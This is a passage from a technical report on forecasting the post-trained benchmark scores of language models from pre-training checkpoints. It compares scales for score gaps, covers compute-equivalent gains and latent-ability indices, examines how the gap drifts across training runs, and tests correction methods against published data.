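A ratio suits a gap caused by badly formed commands. Suppose a checkpoint could solve a share *a* of the tasks but writes readable commands in only a fraction *v* of its sessions, and *v* is the same for every task. Its score is then *s* = *va*. If post-training makes every session readable and changes nothing else, the finished score is *a*, and the ratio of the finished score to the checkpoint's score is 1/*v*. Two checkpoints have the same ratio only if they have the same *v*, which tends to rise during a run as the training data changes.

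Correcting for guessing changes the ratio between two scores on a multiple-choice test. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *r*, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*, so *k* = (*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). On a four-option exam, where *r* is 25%, a rise from 30% to 60% doubles the raw score but multiplies *k* by seven, from 6.7% to 46.7%. The same rise removes 43% of the errors with or without the correction.

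### The same gaps on four scales

The table below uses SWE-bench Verified scores from Yu and colleagues, who used an ordinary scaffold for the base models, and from Qin, Huang and colleagues, who used ASAP. Correcting for chance wouldn't change these scores, because the tasks aren't multiple choice.

| Model and source | Scores (%) | Points | Ratio | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
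| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Yu and colleagues | 20.2 to 69.2 | 49.0 | 3.43 | 61% | 2.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qin, Huang and colleagues | 34.2 to 49.4 | 15.2 | 1.44 | 23% | 0.63 |
| MiMo-V2.5, Qin, Huang and colleagues | 37.7 to 74.0 | 36.3 | 1.96 | 58% | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Yu and colleagues | 0.0 to 80.6 | 80.6 | Undefined | 81% | Infinite |

No scale makes the gaps equal. We can prove this for the two Qwen rows. The gap between 34.2% and 49.4% lies inside the gap between 20.2% and 69.2%, so any scale that gives higher numbers to higher scores makes the first gap smaller. Both rows compare the same base model with the same post-trained release, so the difference between the gaps comes from the test set-ups. An evaluator can remove it only by matching the set-ups.

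The choice of scale matters most when a new checkpoint scores far from the old one. The table shows the forecasts for checkpoints that score 5%, 37.7% and 80%, assuming that Qwen's gap from the ASAP comparison is constant on each scale in turn.

| Constant quantity | Forecast from 5% | Forecast from 37.7% | Forecast from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 20.2 | 52.9 | 95.2 |
| Ratio | 7.2 | 54.4 | 115.5 |
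| Errors removed | 26.9 | 52.1 | 84.6 |
| Log-odds | 9.0 | 53.2 | 88.2 |

From a base score of 5%, the highest forecast is nearly four times the lowest, and from 80%, the ratio gives a score above 100%. MiMo's base model scored 37.7%, close to Qwen's 34.2%, so the four forecasts for it are within 2.3 points of each other. All four are about 20 points below the 74.0% that MiMo's finished version scored, because MiMo gained more than Qwen did. The developer's choice of scale would have made little difference to that error.

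### Zero scores and mixed tasks

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base score of zero leaves both the ratio and the log-odds gap undefined. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts before taking the log-odds. For 0 out of 500 tasks this gives −6.9, and the gap to 80.6% becomes 8.3. If the test had only 50 tasks, a score of zero would give −4.6 and a gap of 6.0, so the gap would depend on the number of tasks even if the model were the same. It is more honest to use the 95% upper bound for 0 out of 500, which is 0.6%, and report that the log-odds gap is probably at least 6.5.

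When a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, the log-odds of the average score can understate the gain on each task. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 98.2% of the time and the other half 1.8% of the time, for an average of 50%. Post-training then adds 1 to the log-odds of every task. The easy half rises to 99.3% and the hard half to 4.7%, so the average rises to only 52%, a gain of 0.08 in log-odds.

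This is a realistic worry for SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen's base model solved some tasks in every ASAP attempt and many others in none. Assuming constant log-odds is therefore more defensible for individual tasks, or for groups of tasks of similar difficulty, than for the total score. Estimating each task's success rate takes repeated attempts, which use more compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

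A developer might instead ask how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to estimate this in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*. The training should be efficient, so that *C* is the least compute that reaches this score.
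2. Measure the score of such a model with the enhancement added.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

They applied it to five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing between candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They call all five "post-training enhancements", including those that don't change the weights.

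Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. They could often establish only a lower bound on the gain, by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model trained to spot correct solutions picked one. Together, the two models beat a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26.

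With enough data, they could fit a curve of score against compute. In another mathematics experiment, about 200 times more pre-training raised the score by 20 points, while checking each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer raised it by 8. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, gaining those 8 points through pre-training would take about 200^(8/20), or 8, times as much compute.

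Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, gives a range of 5 to 20 times in its headline and 5 to 30 times in its text. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Individual estimates vary widely around these round figures. Fine-tuning on scientific text and taking a majority vote over many answers together had an estimated gain of 6 on GSM8K and 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the estimates from that curve implausibly high. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when people judged its responses but none on many standard language tests.

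The estimates also depend on which models supply the curve. Prompting models to reason step by step gave Google's PaLM models a gain of at least 9 on several tests. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the prompt look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models on eight other datasets, seven gains were between 1.2 and 2. The eighth, 0.05, was meaningless because the larger plain model had scored below the smaller one, so the curve sloped the wrong way. Normally, a gain that low would mean that the prompt did serious harm.

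A very high gain can likewise mean only that more compute barely helps on that test. Researchers may also have chosen benchmarks on which their methods do especially well. Multiplying the gains from several enhancements could overstate their combined effect, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when the enhancements serve the same task.

The method may not yield an estimate for agentic tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model is far larger than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but still scored zero in the ordinary scaffold, so there is no sign that any amount of plain pre-training would reach Qwen's post-trained 69.2%. Davidson and colleagues declined to estimate the gain in cases like this. ASAP gives non-zero scores, but its six base models come from four families, and a reliable curve needs one family trained at several sizes.

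### Later estimates, and gains that change with size

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the idea to reasoning training almost a year after OpenAI released o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to find the compute that matched a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high effort had a compute gain of about 9× over GPT-4o. A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of about 10×, with values between 1× and 100×.

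The Claude estimate assumes that version 3.7 is version 3.5 with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. It also combines the effects of training and inference-time compute. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and the longer thinking. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

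The tenfold figure also covers only part of the post-training gap. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been post-trained, so the comparison starts well above a base model. In a later essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

Even a well-measured gain may not hold for a larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function *f*(*C*), such that a new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. In experiments comparing a modern transformer with an older kind of network, the gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. These results show that the gain can be far from constant, but they come from tiny training runs that tested changes to pre-training, so they don't show how post-training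 gains grow. A report of a compute-equivalent gain should include the benchmark and the amount of compute at which it holds.

### Time horizons and latent ability

A time horizon turns success rates into a length of task. In a simple model, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls with length. The log-odds of success are then β · ln(*h*/*t*), so a gain of *g* in log-odds multiplies the horizon by *e*^(*g*/β). If β were 1 and every SWE-bench task took people equally long, Qwen's two gaps would multiply its horizon by 8.9 and by 1.9. A horizon is easier to picture than log-odds, but it inherits the disagreement between the set-ups. A checkpoint that fails even the shortest tasks has no measurable horizon.

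Latent-ability scores combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the index models each score as

*score* = σ(*slope* · (*ability* − *difficulty*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The fit finds one ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Two models can then be compared without having taken the same tests, provided that other models link the tests together. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two.

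*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts the method and uses ten points per unit of log-odds. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. An agent ten points above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one twenty points above passes 88%. The fit also uses how far each run finished above or below a human reference solution, so two agents that both fail a task can still get different scores. This adds information about failures that no transformation of a pass rate could supply.

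Equal steps on such a scale may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, much as they do for IQ. The pace of progress also changes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A five-point gap therefore equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace and four at the new one.

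A base checkpoint fits this model poorly, because the model assumes that one ability explains all its scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro and 0% on SWE-bench Verified. Its post-trained version gained modestly on the first and 81 points on the second, and no single increase in ability describes both gains. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the ECI also takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings. This hides the effect of those settings. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead treats each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker. An evaluator could also treat a base model and its post-trained version as separate test-takers, but that wouldn't solve the uneven gains.

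### Apparent jumps

The choice of scale can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose four checkpoints score 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 50%. The gains are 0.9, 8 and 41 points, so the last step looks like a breakthrough, but in log-odds each step is about 2.3. Ratios can also make steady progress in points look like a slowdown. If successive checkpoints solve 1, 10 and 20 of 500 tasks, the score rises by about 2 points each time, but the ratio is 10 for the first step and 2 for the second.

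All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect, because small improvements on each part of an answer compound. If an answer has 30 independent parts, increasing the success rate on each from 90% to 99% raises the score from 4% to 74%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability came from metrics like this, and that smoother metrics showed gradual improvement.

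An all-or-nothing metric can still be the right one, because a program with one wrong character may not run, and an attack that fails at the last step doesn't get the attacker in. For someone worried about the outcome, the jump from 4% to 74% is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

Some jumps remain on a smoother scale too. In the training run that Qin, Huang and colleagues followed with ASAP, the score rose from 10.2% at the end of stage two to 27.3% at the end of stage three, then to 30.0% and 30.7% in the last two stages. The gains were 17, 2.7 and 0.7 points, or 1.20, 0.13 and 0.03 in log-odds. The gain in stage three is by far the largest on both scales, so it isn't an artifact of the scale. A change in the training is a better explanation, because stage three introduced agent transcripts and lengthened the training passages from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Both changes came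 together, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

A smooth curve doesn't guarantee a useful forecast, because the forecast usually has to be converted back into a success rate. If the forecast is 50%, an error of up to 1 in log-odds in either direction means the actual rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The smooth quantity may also leave out what determines success, as Decisive-Action BPB does when a single wrong character breaks an edit.

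Rescaling can't separate tied scores either, such as the five zeros on SWE-bench Verified. A curve fitted to base checkpoints, however smooth, contains no information about a post-training recipe that the developer hasn't chosen yet.

### Which scale to use

Percentage points are the best unit for reporting a gap, along with both raw scores and both protocols. Readers can calculate the ratio, the share of errors removed and the log-odds gap from the raw scores, but they can't recover the scores from a ratio or a log-odds gap alone.

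Log-odds are a sensible default for fitting a correction to checkpoints with different starting scores, if the scores are clearly above zero and below 100%. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator should correct for chance first. The evaluator should also check whether assuming that post-training removes a constant share of errors fits past models better, ideally using models left out of the fit. This check matters most on tests where most scores are already high. Whichever scale the developer uses, they should convert the forecast and its range back into a score before anyone compares them with a safety threshold.

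Compute-equivalent gain is useful for deciding whether to spend money on post-training or on a larger pre-training run. It is a poor basis for a safety forecast because small changes to the fitted curve can change the estimate severalfold. Time horizons help estimate how much human work an agent could replace, provided the checkpoint can complete some of the tasks.

Latent-ability scores suit broad comparisons between generations of models. They are less suitable for measuring a specific danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a model that is unusually good at hacking could have an unremarkable overall score.

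When a checkpoint scores zero, none of these scales will help. The developer needs a test that the checkpoint can partly pass, for example by adapting the scaffold, starting the session near the decisive step, or giving credit for partial progress.

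## Whether the gap stays constant during a training run

A developer can reuse a gap measured at one checkpoint later in the run only if base and post-trained scores rise together. Let *s*(*t*) be a checkpoint's score after *t* tokens of training, and *S*(*t*) the score of the same weights after a fixed post-training recipe. If a developer measures the gap at *t*₁ and adds it to the base score at *t*₂, the error is

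*actual* − *forecast* = [*S*(*t*₂) − *S*(*t*₁)] − [*s*(*t*₂) − *s*(*t*₁)]

The forecast is too low if the post-trained score has risen faster than the base score, and too high if it has risen more slowly.

### Twenty-three checkpoints of one run

The best data on this come from 801-30B-A3B, the model whose training *No Second Run* describes. The team fine-tuned 23 of its checkpoints on the same small SFT mix of 6.33 billion tokens, split almost equally between mathematics, science and code, with about 5% for instruction-following. Early checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so the team trained the 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens for two passes through the mix and the ten later ones for one.

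The table shows seven of the 23. The base score is an average over 22 benchmarks, and the score after SFT is an average over a different set of 13.

| Training step | Passes of SFT | Base average | Average after SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63,000 | 2 | 58.74 | 62.22 | 3.48 |
| 123,000 | 2 | 60.96 | 65.34 | 4.38 |
| 159,000 | 2 | 61.41 | 66.22 | 4.81 |
| 210,000 | 2 | 60.76 | 66.83 | 6.07 |
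| 225,000 | 1 | 64.05 | 69.62 | 5.57 |
| 243,000 | 1 | 64.59 | 70.54 | 5.95 |
| 345,000 | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 | 7.72 |

The gap between the two scores widened during two parts of the run. Between steps 159,000 and 210,000, the base average fell from 61.41 to 60.76 while the average after SFT rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the base average gained 0.6 points and the average after SFT gained 2.4. The team calls this false stagnation and warns that a developer who watched only the base score might stop training too early or change a recipe that was working.

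The two averages come from different tests, so the last column isn't a true gap and its size means little. A fixed correction would work only if the difference stayed roughly constant, but it grew by 2.6 points in the first group and 2.2 in the second. A developer who added the difference at step 63,000 to the base average at step 210,000 would have forecast 64.2, when the real score was 66.8.

Part of this growth could come from the choice of tests. If the base benchmarks were closer to their ceiling than the post-SFT ones, the base average would level off first even if post-training added the same amount of ability at every checkpoint. Using the same benchmarks before and after SFT would settle this. Noise may also have contributed, since there was only one SFT run per checkpoint.

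The training step predicts the average after SFT better than the base average does. The rank correlations, calculated from the team's published scores, are about 0.96 in both groups for the training step, compared with 0.796 and 0.438 for the base average. Most abilities improve as a run goes on, so the training step wouldn't help compare two different runs. Within a run, though, a correction should account for how many tokens the checkpoint was trained on as well as its score.

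A change in the training data moved the scores more than trillions of extra tokens had. After step 210,000, the team cut web text from 48% of the mixture to 23% and increased the share of papers, books, and questions with answers. It also changed a setting for how the model encodes word positions. The base average had barely moved for 87,000 steps but rose 3.3 points in the next 15,000. The average after SFT rose 2.8 points, even though the later checkpoint had half as much SFT. Because the amount of SFT also changed, these scores don't show whether the new mixture widened or narrowed the gap.

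### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also go up and down between checkpoints for no lasting reason. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. They measured the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next,

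*MTV* = (1/(*m* − 1)) · Σₜ |*L*(*t* + 1) − *L*(*t*)|

where *L*(*t*) is the score at checkpoint *t* and *m* is the number of checkpoints. The name stands for mean total variation. It did not consistently shrink as the models got bigger, so a developer can't assume that a frontier model will have steadier scores.

For the largest model, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across the last fifth of the checkpoints. Individual categories varied more, by 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.1 on exams. Answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong long after early training.

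If the 801 scores are about as noisy, the reversal between steps 159,000 and 210,000 is weak evidence. Two independent scores that each have a standard deviation of 0.6 will differ by 0.65 or more about 45% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The longer trends are much harder to explain as noise, because the scores after SFT followed the order of training almost exactly, and noise would have scrambled that order.

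Noise can still make a correction wrong if a developer measures it at only one checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoint scores 3 points above its trend by chance, but its post-trained version scores on its own trend. The measured gap will be 3 points too small, and every later forecast that uses it will be 3 points too low.

Nishida and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints into one model. This cut the standard deviation of the largest model's overall score to about 0.4 points. It also raised the score a little, so a developer who averages weights for the new checkpoint should do the same for the checkpoints used to fit the correction, or the forecast will be slightly too high.

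### Agent transcripts in pre-training

Qin, Huang and colleagues saw the sharpest change within a run in stage three of their nine-checkpoint series. The training data began to include both agent transcripts and longer passages at that stage, and the ASAP score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% to 27.3%. Most of the rise came in the first two-thirds of the stage, by which point the score had reached 23.0%.

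The share of sessions that produced a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%. Better formatting doesn't explain the improvement, since 97% of tool calls were already valid at the end of stage two. The longer passages may also have helped, because the team had to artificially stretch the stage-two model's context to fit the sessions.

Ordinary benchmarks showed almost none of this progress. Qin, Huang and colleagues compared the checkpoint two-thirds of the way through each stage with the one at the end. The ordinary benchmark score combines tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

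| Stage | Change in ASAP score (points) | Change in ordinary score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, general pre-training | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2, falling learning rate, instruction data | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3, agent transcripts, 32,000-token passages | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4, 128,000-token passages | +1.10 | −0.13 |

Each ASAP score comes from 4,000 sessions, so the later differences have a standard error of up to about 1 point. The changes in stages two and four could therefore be due to chance, but those in stages one and three are too large for that. A developer who forecast agentic ability from the ordinary score would have expected the most progress in stage two, when there was little, and almost none in stage three.

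The team didn't post-train these nine checkpoints, so it's less clear what happened to the gap. It shrank by 17 points if post-training would have taught the model the same skills anyway, because the score after post-training then didn't change, but if the gap stayed constant, that score rose by 17 points.

Other experiments suggest that the finished score rises, but by less than the base score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, made a model called AgentFounder by continuing the pre-training of the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 300 billion tokens, mostly synthetic examples of agents planning searches and choosing between next steps. They then applied SFT to both the original base model and AgentFounder, using each of three datasets in turn. The table shows the scores after SFT, as percentages.

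| SFT dataset | BrowseComp, original | BrowseComp, retrained | GAIA, original | GAIA, retrained | Humanity's Last Exam, original | Humanity's Last Exam, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9 | 31.4 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 23.5 | 30.4 |
| B | 28.6 | 39.9 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| C | 24.5 | 38.8 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 27.9 | 28.9 |

BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web. Across the tests, including a Chinese version of BrowseComp, the average gain was about 6 points with each SFT dataset. Gains on individual tests ranged from 1 to 14 points and depended on the SFT data, so even the benefit that survives post-training varies.

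Some of these differences are probably noise. GAIA had only 103 questions, so its smallest gain is one question. In a separate experiment with dataset A, a version trained on just 50 billion tokens of agent data scored 35.5% on BrowseComp, higher than the 31.4% in the table.

Su and colleagues didn't report how the two base models performed before SFT, so the gap can't be calculated from their results either. But in Singhal and colleagues' Nemotron experiment, also on SWE-bench Verified, mid-training on code and agent transcripts raised the score after SFT by only 0.8 to 3.8 points, whereas stage three added 17 points to a base model's score. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it supports the view that training on agent transcripts mostly produces gains that post-training would have produced later.

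The direction of the error then depends on when the developer measured the gap. Suppose training on transcripts raises the base score from 10% to 27% and the post-trained score from 50% to 54%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 27. A developer who keeps using the old gap will forecast 67%, which is 13 points too high and might lead them to delay a safe model. A developer who measured the gap on last year's model after it had trained on transcripts, and applies it to this year's model before it has trained on any, will forecast 37% when the true figure is 50%.

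Mid-training can also lower a model's scores on some tests before post-training while raising its scores on others afterward. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch to study how the stages of training affect each other. When they continued pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of mathematics text, its average on six common-sense and science tests fell. After the same SFT, its score on a corrected version of GSM8K rose from 6.0% to 19.3%. A developer who tracked only the general tests would have thought the model was getting worse. The benefit of RL over SFT alone also tended to grow with the amount of mathematics text.

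### Checkpoints with a high learning rate

Scores tend to improve when developers lower the learning rate late in a run, and a checkpoint from the middle lacks this improvement. Qi and colleagues measured the effect by training one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, completing the learning-rate decay in each run. They compared these models with checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion, after giving all four the same SFT on 100,000 mathematics problems. The last two columns show how many problems from the two easiest levels of the MATH benchmark each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

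| Model | Base average (%) | Level 1, after SFT (%) | Level 2, after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

At 40 billion tokens, the base averages of the complete run and the mid-run checkpoint differed by 0.3 points, but the complete run solved nearly twice as many Level 1 problems after SFT. Post-training a mid-run checkpoint can therefore give too low an estimate of the finished system's performance, even if the post-training recipe is exactly right. The models were tiny and solved under 4% of these problems with one attempt, so the size of the effect may be very different in a large model.

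*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compares models trained with a learning rate that stayed constant, fell moderately, or fell to zero. Models whose learning rate stayed higher had worse pre-training metrics but often performed as well as the others or better after SFT.

Qi and colleagues compared complete short runs with the early part of a long one and tested mathematics. The later experiment instead compared complete runs and chose the SFT learning rate that gave each model its best score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Both results may hold in their own settings, and both show that lowering the learning rate changes the base score and the score after SFT by different amounts. A gap measured before the learning rate is lowered may therefore not apply afterwards.

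The learning rate can't explain why the difference grew in the 801 run, because all 23 checkpoints come from the first 11.5 trillion tokens, when the team held the rate constant. In the final 200 billion tokens, the team cut the learning rate to a tenth while also lengthening the passages and making agent transcripts 15% of the data.

With these last stages complete, the base model averaged 81.3 after the same SFT mix, on what appears to be the same 13 benchmarks, up from 72.9 for the checkpoint at step 345,000. If the test settings and the amount of SFT were the same, the last 300 billion tokens added about 8 points, compared with 2.4 over the previous 3.4 trillion. One likely reason is that a model trained only on passages of 4,096 tokens can't reason at length, however good its SFT examples are. A correction fitted to the 23 checkpoints could not have predicted this increase.

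### Very long pre-training

More pre-training may eventually make the post-trained model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-1B scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks when its base model had been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They propose that longer pre-training makes a model's weights more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model has learned. If this happens during a run, a gap measured at an earlier checkpoint would overestimate the post-trained score.

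The effect may not occur in larger models in practice. Springer and colleagues saw it in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens but not in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion. If the number of tokens per parameter determines when the effect appears, OLMo-7B would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point, but nobody has established this. The 801 model was trained on about 390 tokens per parameter, or 3,900 for each of the 3 billion parameters it uses at a time. Its scores after SFT were still rising at the last of the 23 checkpoints.

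Qi and colleagues object that comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run mixes up the effect of the number of tokens with that of the learning rate's state. Their own models all completed their learning-rate schedules, but still gained little from very long pre-training. After SFT, the mathematics accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model, measured by majority vote over 16 answers, rose from 8% at 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion. On other kinds of reasoning, some scores fell after 160 billion tokens. RL improved the scores but didn't remove the plateau.

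In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate is part of the cause. Lowering it leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where small weight changes raise the loss more, and SFT then makes the model forget more. This would help explain why a constant learning rate can lead to a better model after SFT. It also means a developer can't judge the risk from the token count alone.

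### When to discard an earlier correction

A developer should discard a correction when the run first includes instruction data or agent transcripts, when their share of the mixture changes a lot, or when the learning rate starts to fall. A developer should also discard it when the training passages become much longer, at least for tests that involve long reasoning or many steps. If the SFT used to measure the gap changes, as when the 801 team went from two passes to one, old and new measurements can't be compared.

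Training on more of the same data is less disruptive, but the correction still becomes outdated. In the first phase of the 801 run, the data mixture and learning rate stayed the same, yet the difference between the two averages grew by roughly half a point per trillion tokens. The developer can allow for this drift by measuring the gap at several checkpoints and including the token count in the fit. A single unexpected score does not justify discarding anything unless neighbouring checkpoints confirm it.

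Measuring the gap again takes little compute compared with pre-training. One pass through the 801 team's SFT mix used about 0.05% as many tokens as the whole pre-training run. After a change, the developer could fine-tune a checkpoint from before it and one from after it, each with several random seeds. Running the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning would show whether the gap has moved by more than the noise.

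The most disruptive changes often come together near the end of the run, when little time remains to act on a new measurement. For an earlier warning, a developer could copy a mid-run checkpoint and put the copy through a short version of the final stage, with the planned data, passage length and drop in learning rate, before fine-tuning it. The copy's score could still be too low, because it will have been trained on fewer tokens than the finished base model.

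## Predicting a post-trained score from a checkpoint

The table gives four ways a developer can use the gap measured on past models to forecast the next model's post-trained score. Here *s* is the checkpoint's score, *Ŝ* is the forecast, and logit(*p*) is the log-odds of *p*.

| Correction | Formula | Data needed from each past model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | *Ŝ* = *s* + *c*, where *c* is the average past gap | A raw score and a finished score on the same test |
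| Constant log-odds shift | logit(*Ŝ*) = logit(*s*) + *g*, where *g* is the average past gap in log-odds | The same, with no scores of 0% or 100% |
| Regression | *Ŝ* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₘ*x*ₘ | Scores *x*₁ to *x*ₘ on several base-model tests, and a finished score |
| Fine-tuned copy | *Ŝ* = *q* + *d*, where *d* is the average past gap between *q* and the finished score | The score *q* of a copy after a short, fixed course of SFT, and a finished score |

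To test a correction fairly, the developer leaves out each past model in turn and predicts its post-trained score using a correction fitted to the others. Each time, the developer must also repeat any choice that used the data, such as which benchmarks to include.

### Constant gaps on MMLU-Pro

In *No Second Run*, the 801 team tested six base models on MMLU-Pro, gave them all the same SFT on 6.33 billion tokens, and tested them again. The table uses those scores for a small test of four forecasts. For each model, the forecasts are fitted to the other five. A plus sign means the model scored above the forecast, and a minus sign means it scored below.

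| Model left out | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | Error, constant addition | Error, constant log-odds | Error, fitted line | Error, average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 68.4 | 80.0 | −9.2 | −5.0 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.0 | 82.1 | −5.0 | −1.5 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 59.3 | 76.6 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.2 | 77.4 | +15.6 | +12.7 | +4.4 | −0.7 |
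| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 69.1 | 79.2 | −11.0 | −6.4 | −1.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.6 | 72.6 | +11.8 | +8.5 | −3.9 | −6.4 |
| Average size of error | | | 9.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Adding a constant to every base score gave the worst predictions, because it can't narrow the range of the scores, which was 26 points for the base models and less than 10 after SFT. A constant log-odds shift narrows the range a little, because it adds fewer points to scores that are already high, but it still underestimated Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by almost 13 points. Correcting for guessing before applying the shift changes none of the log-odds errors by more than a point.

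The forecast in the last column is the average of the other five scores after SFT and doesn't use the checkpoint at all. It was much more accurate than either constant correction and almost as accurate as the fitted line. The two models with low base scores apparently scored low mainly because of something that a short SFT run could fix. Developers should always include this crude forecast in the comparison, because a correction that is no more accurate adds nothing useful from the checkpoint's score.

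The crude forecast did well partly because all six models are similar in size (26 to 35 billion parameters). It would fail badly for a much smaller model. The team also allowed longer answers after SFT than before, and used the best of several protocols only for Gemma's base model. The scores therefore show how well each rule transfers between models, but not how large the gap would be after a full post-training recipe.

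### Regression on several tests

A regression fitted to past models estimates how much the post-trained score rises with each additional point on a base test. For all six models on MMLU-Pro, the fitted slope is 0.23, so a 10-point lead before SFT corresponded to a lead of about 2 points afterwards.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto made this approach well known in 2024 with *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions explained most of the variation. They fitted S-shaped curves relating these dimensions to performance on harder tasks, and the curves predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agentic tests. They called the method observational because it uses existing models, whereas ordinary scaling laws require a series of new training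 runs. PACE, a recent method of the same kind, predicts agentic scores from 100 ordinary questions.

Both methods mostly relate one score of a released model to another. To forecast a post-trained score from a base model, a developer needs base models paired with their post-trained versions, and Yu and colleagues have ten such pairs. The next table uses their published scores to predict post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores from two of their probes, both built from DeepSWE sessions.

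| Predictors | Average error on models in the fit (points) | Average error on the model left out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, forecasting the average of the models | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Patch MCQ | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| pass@32 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Both | 3.2 | 4.7 |

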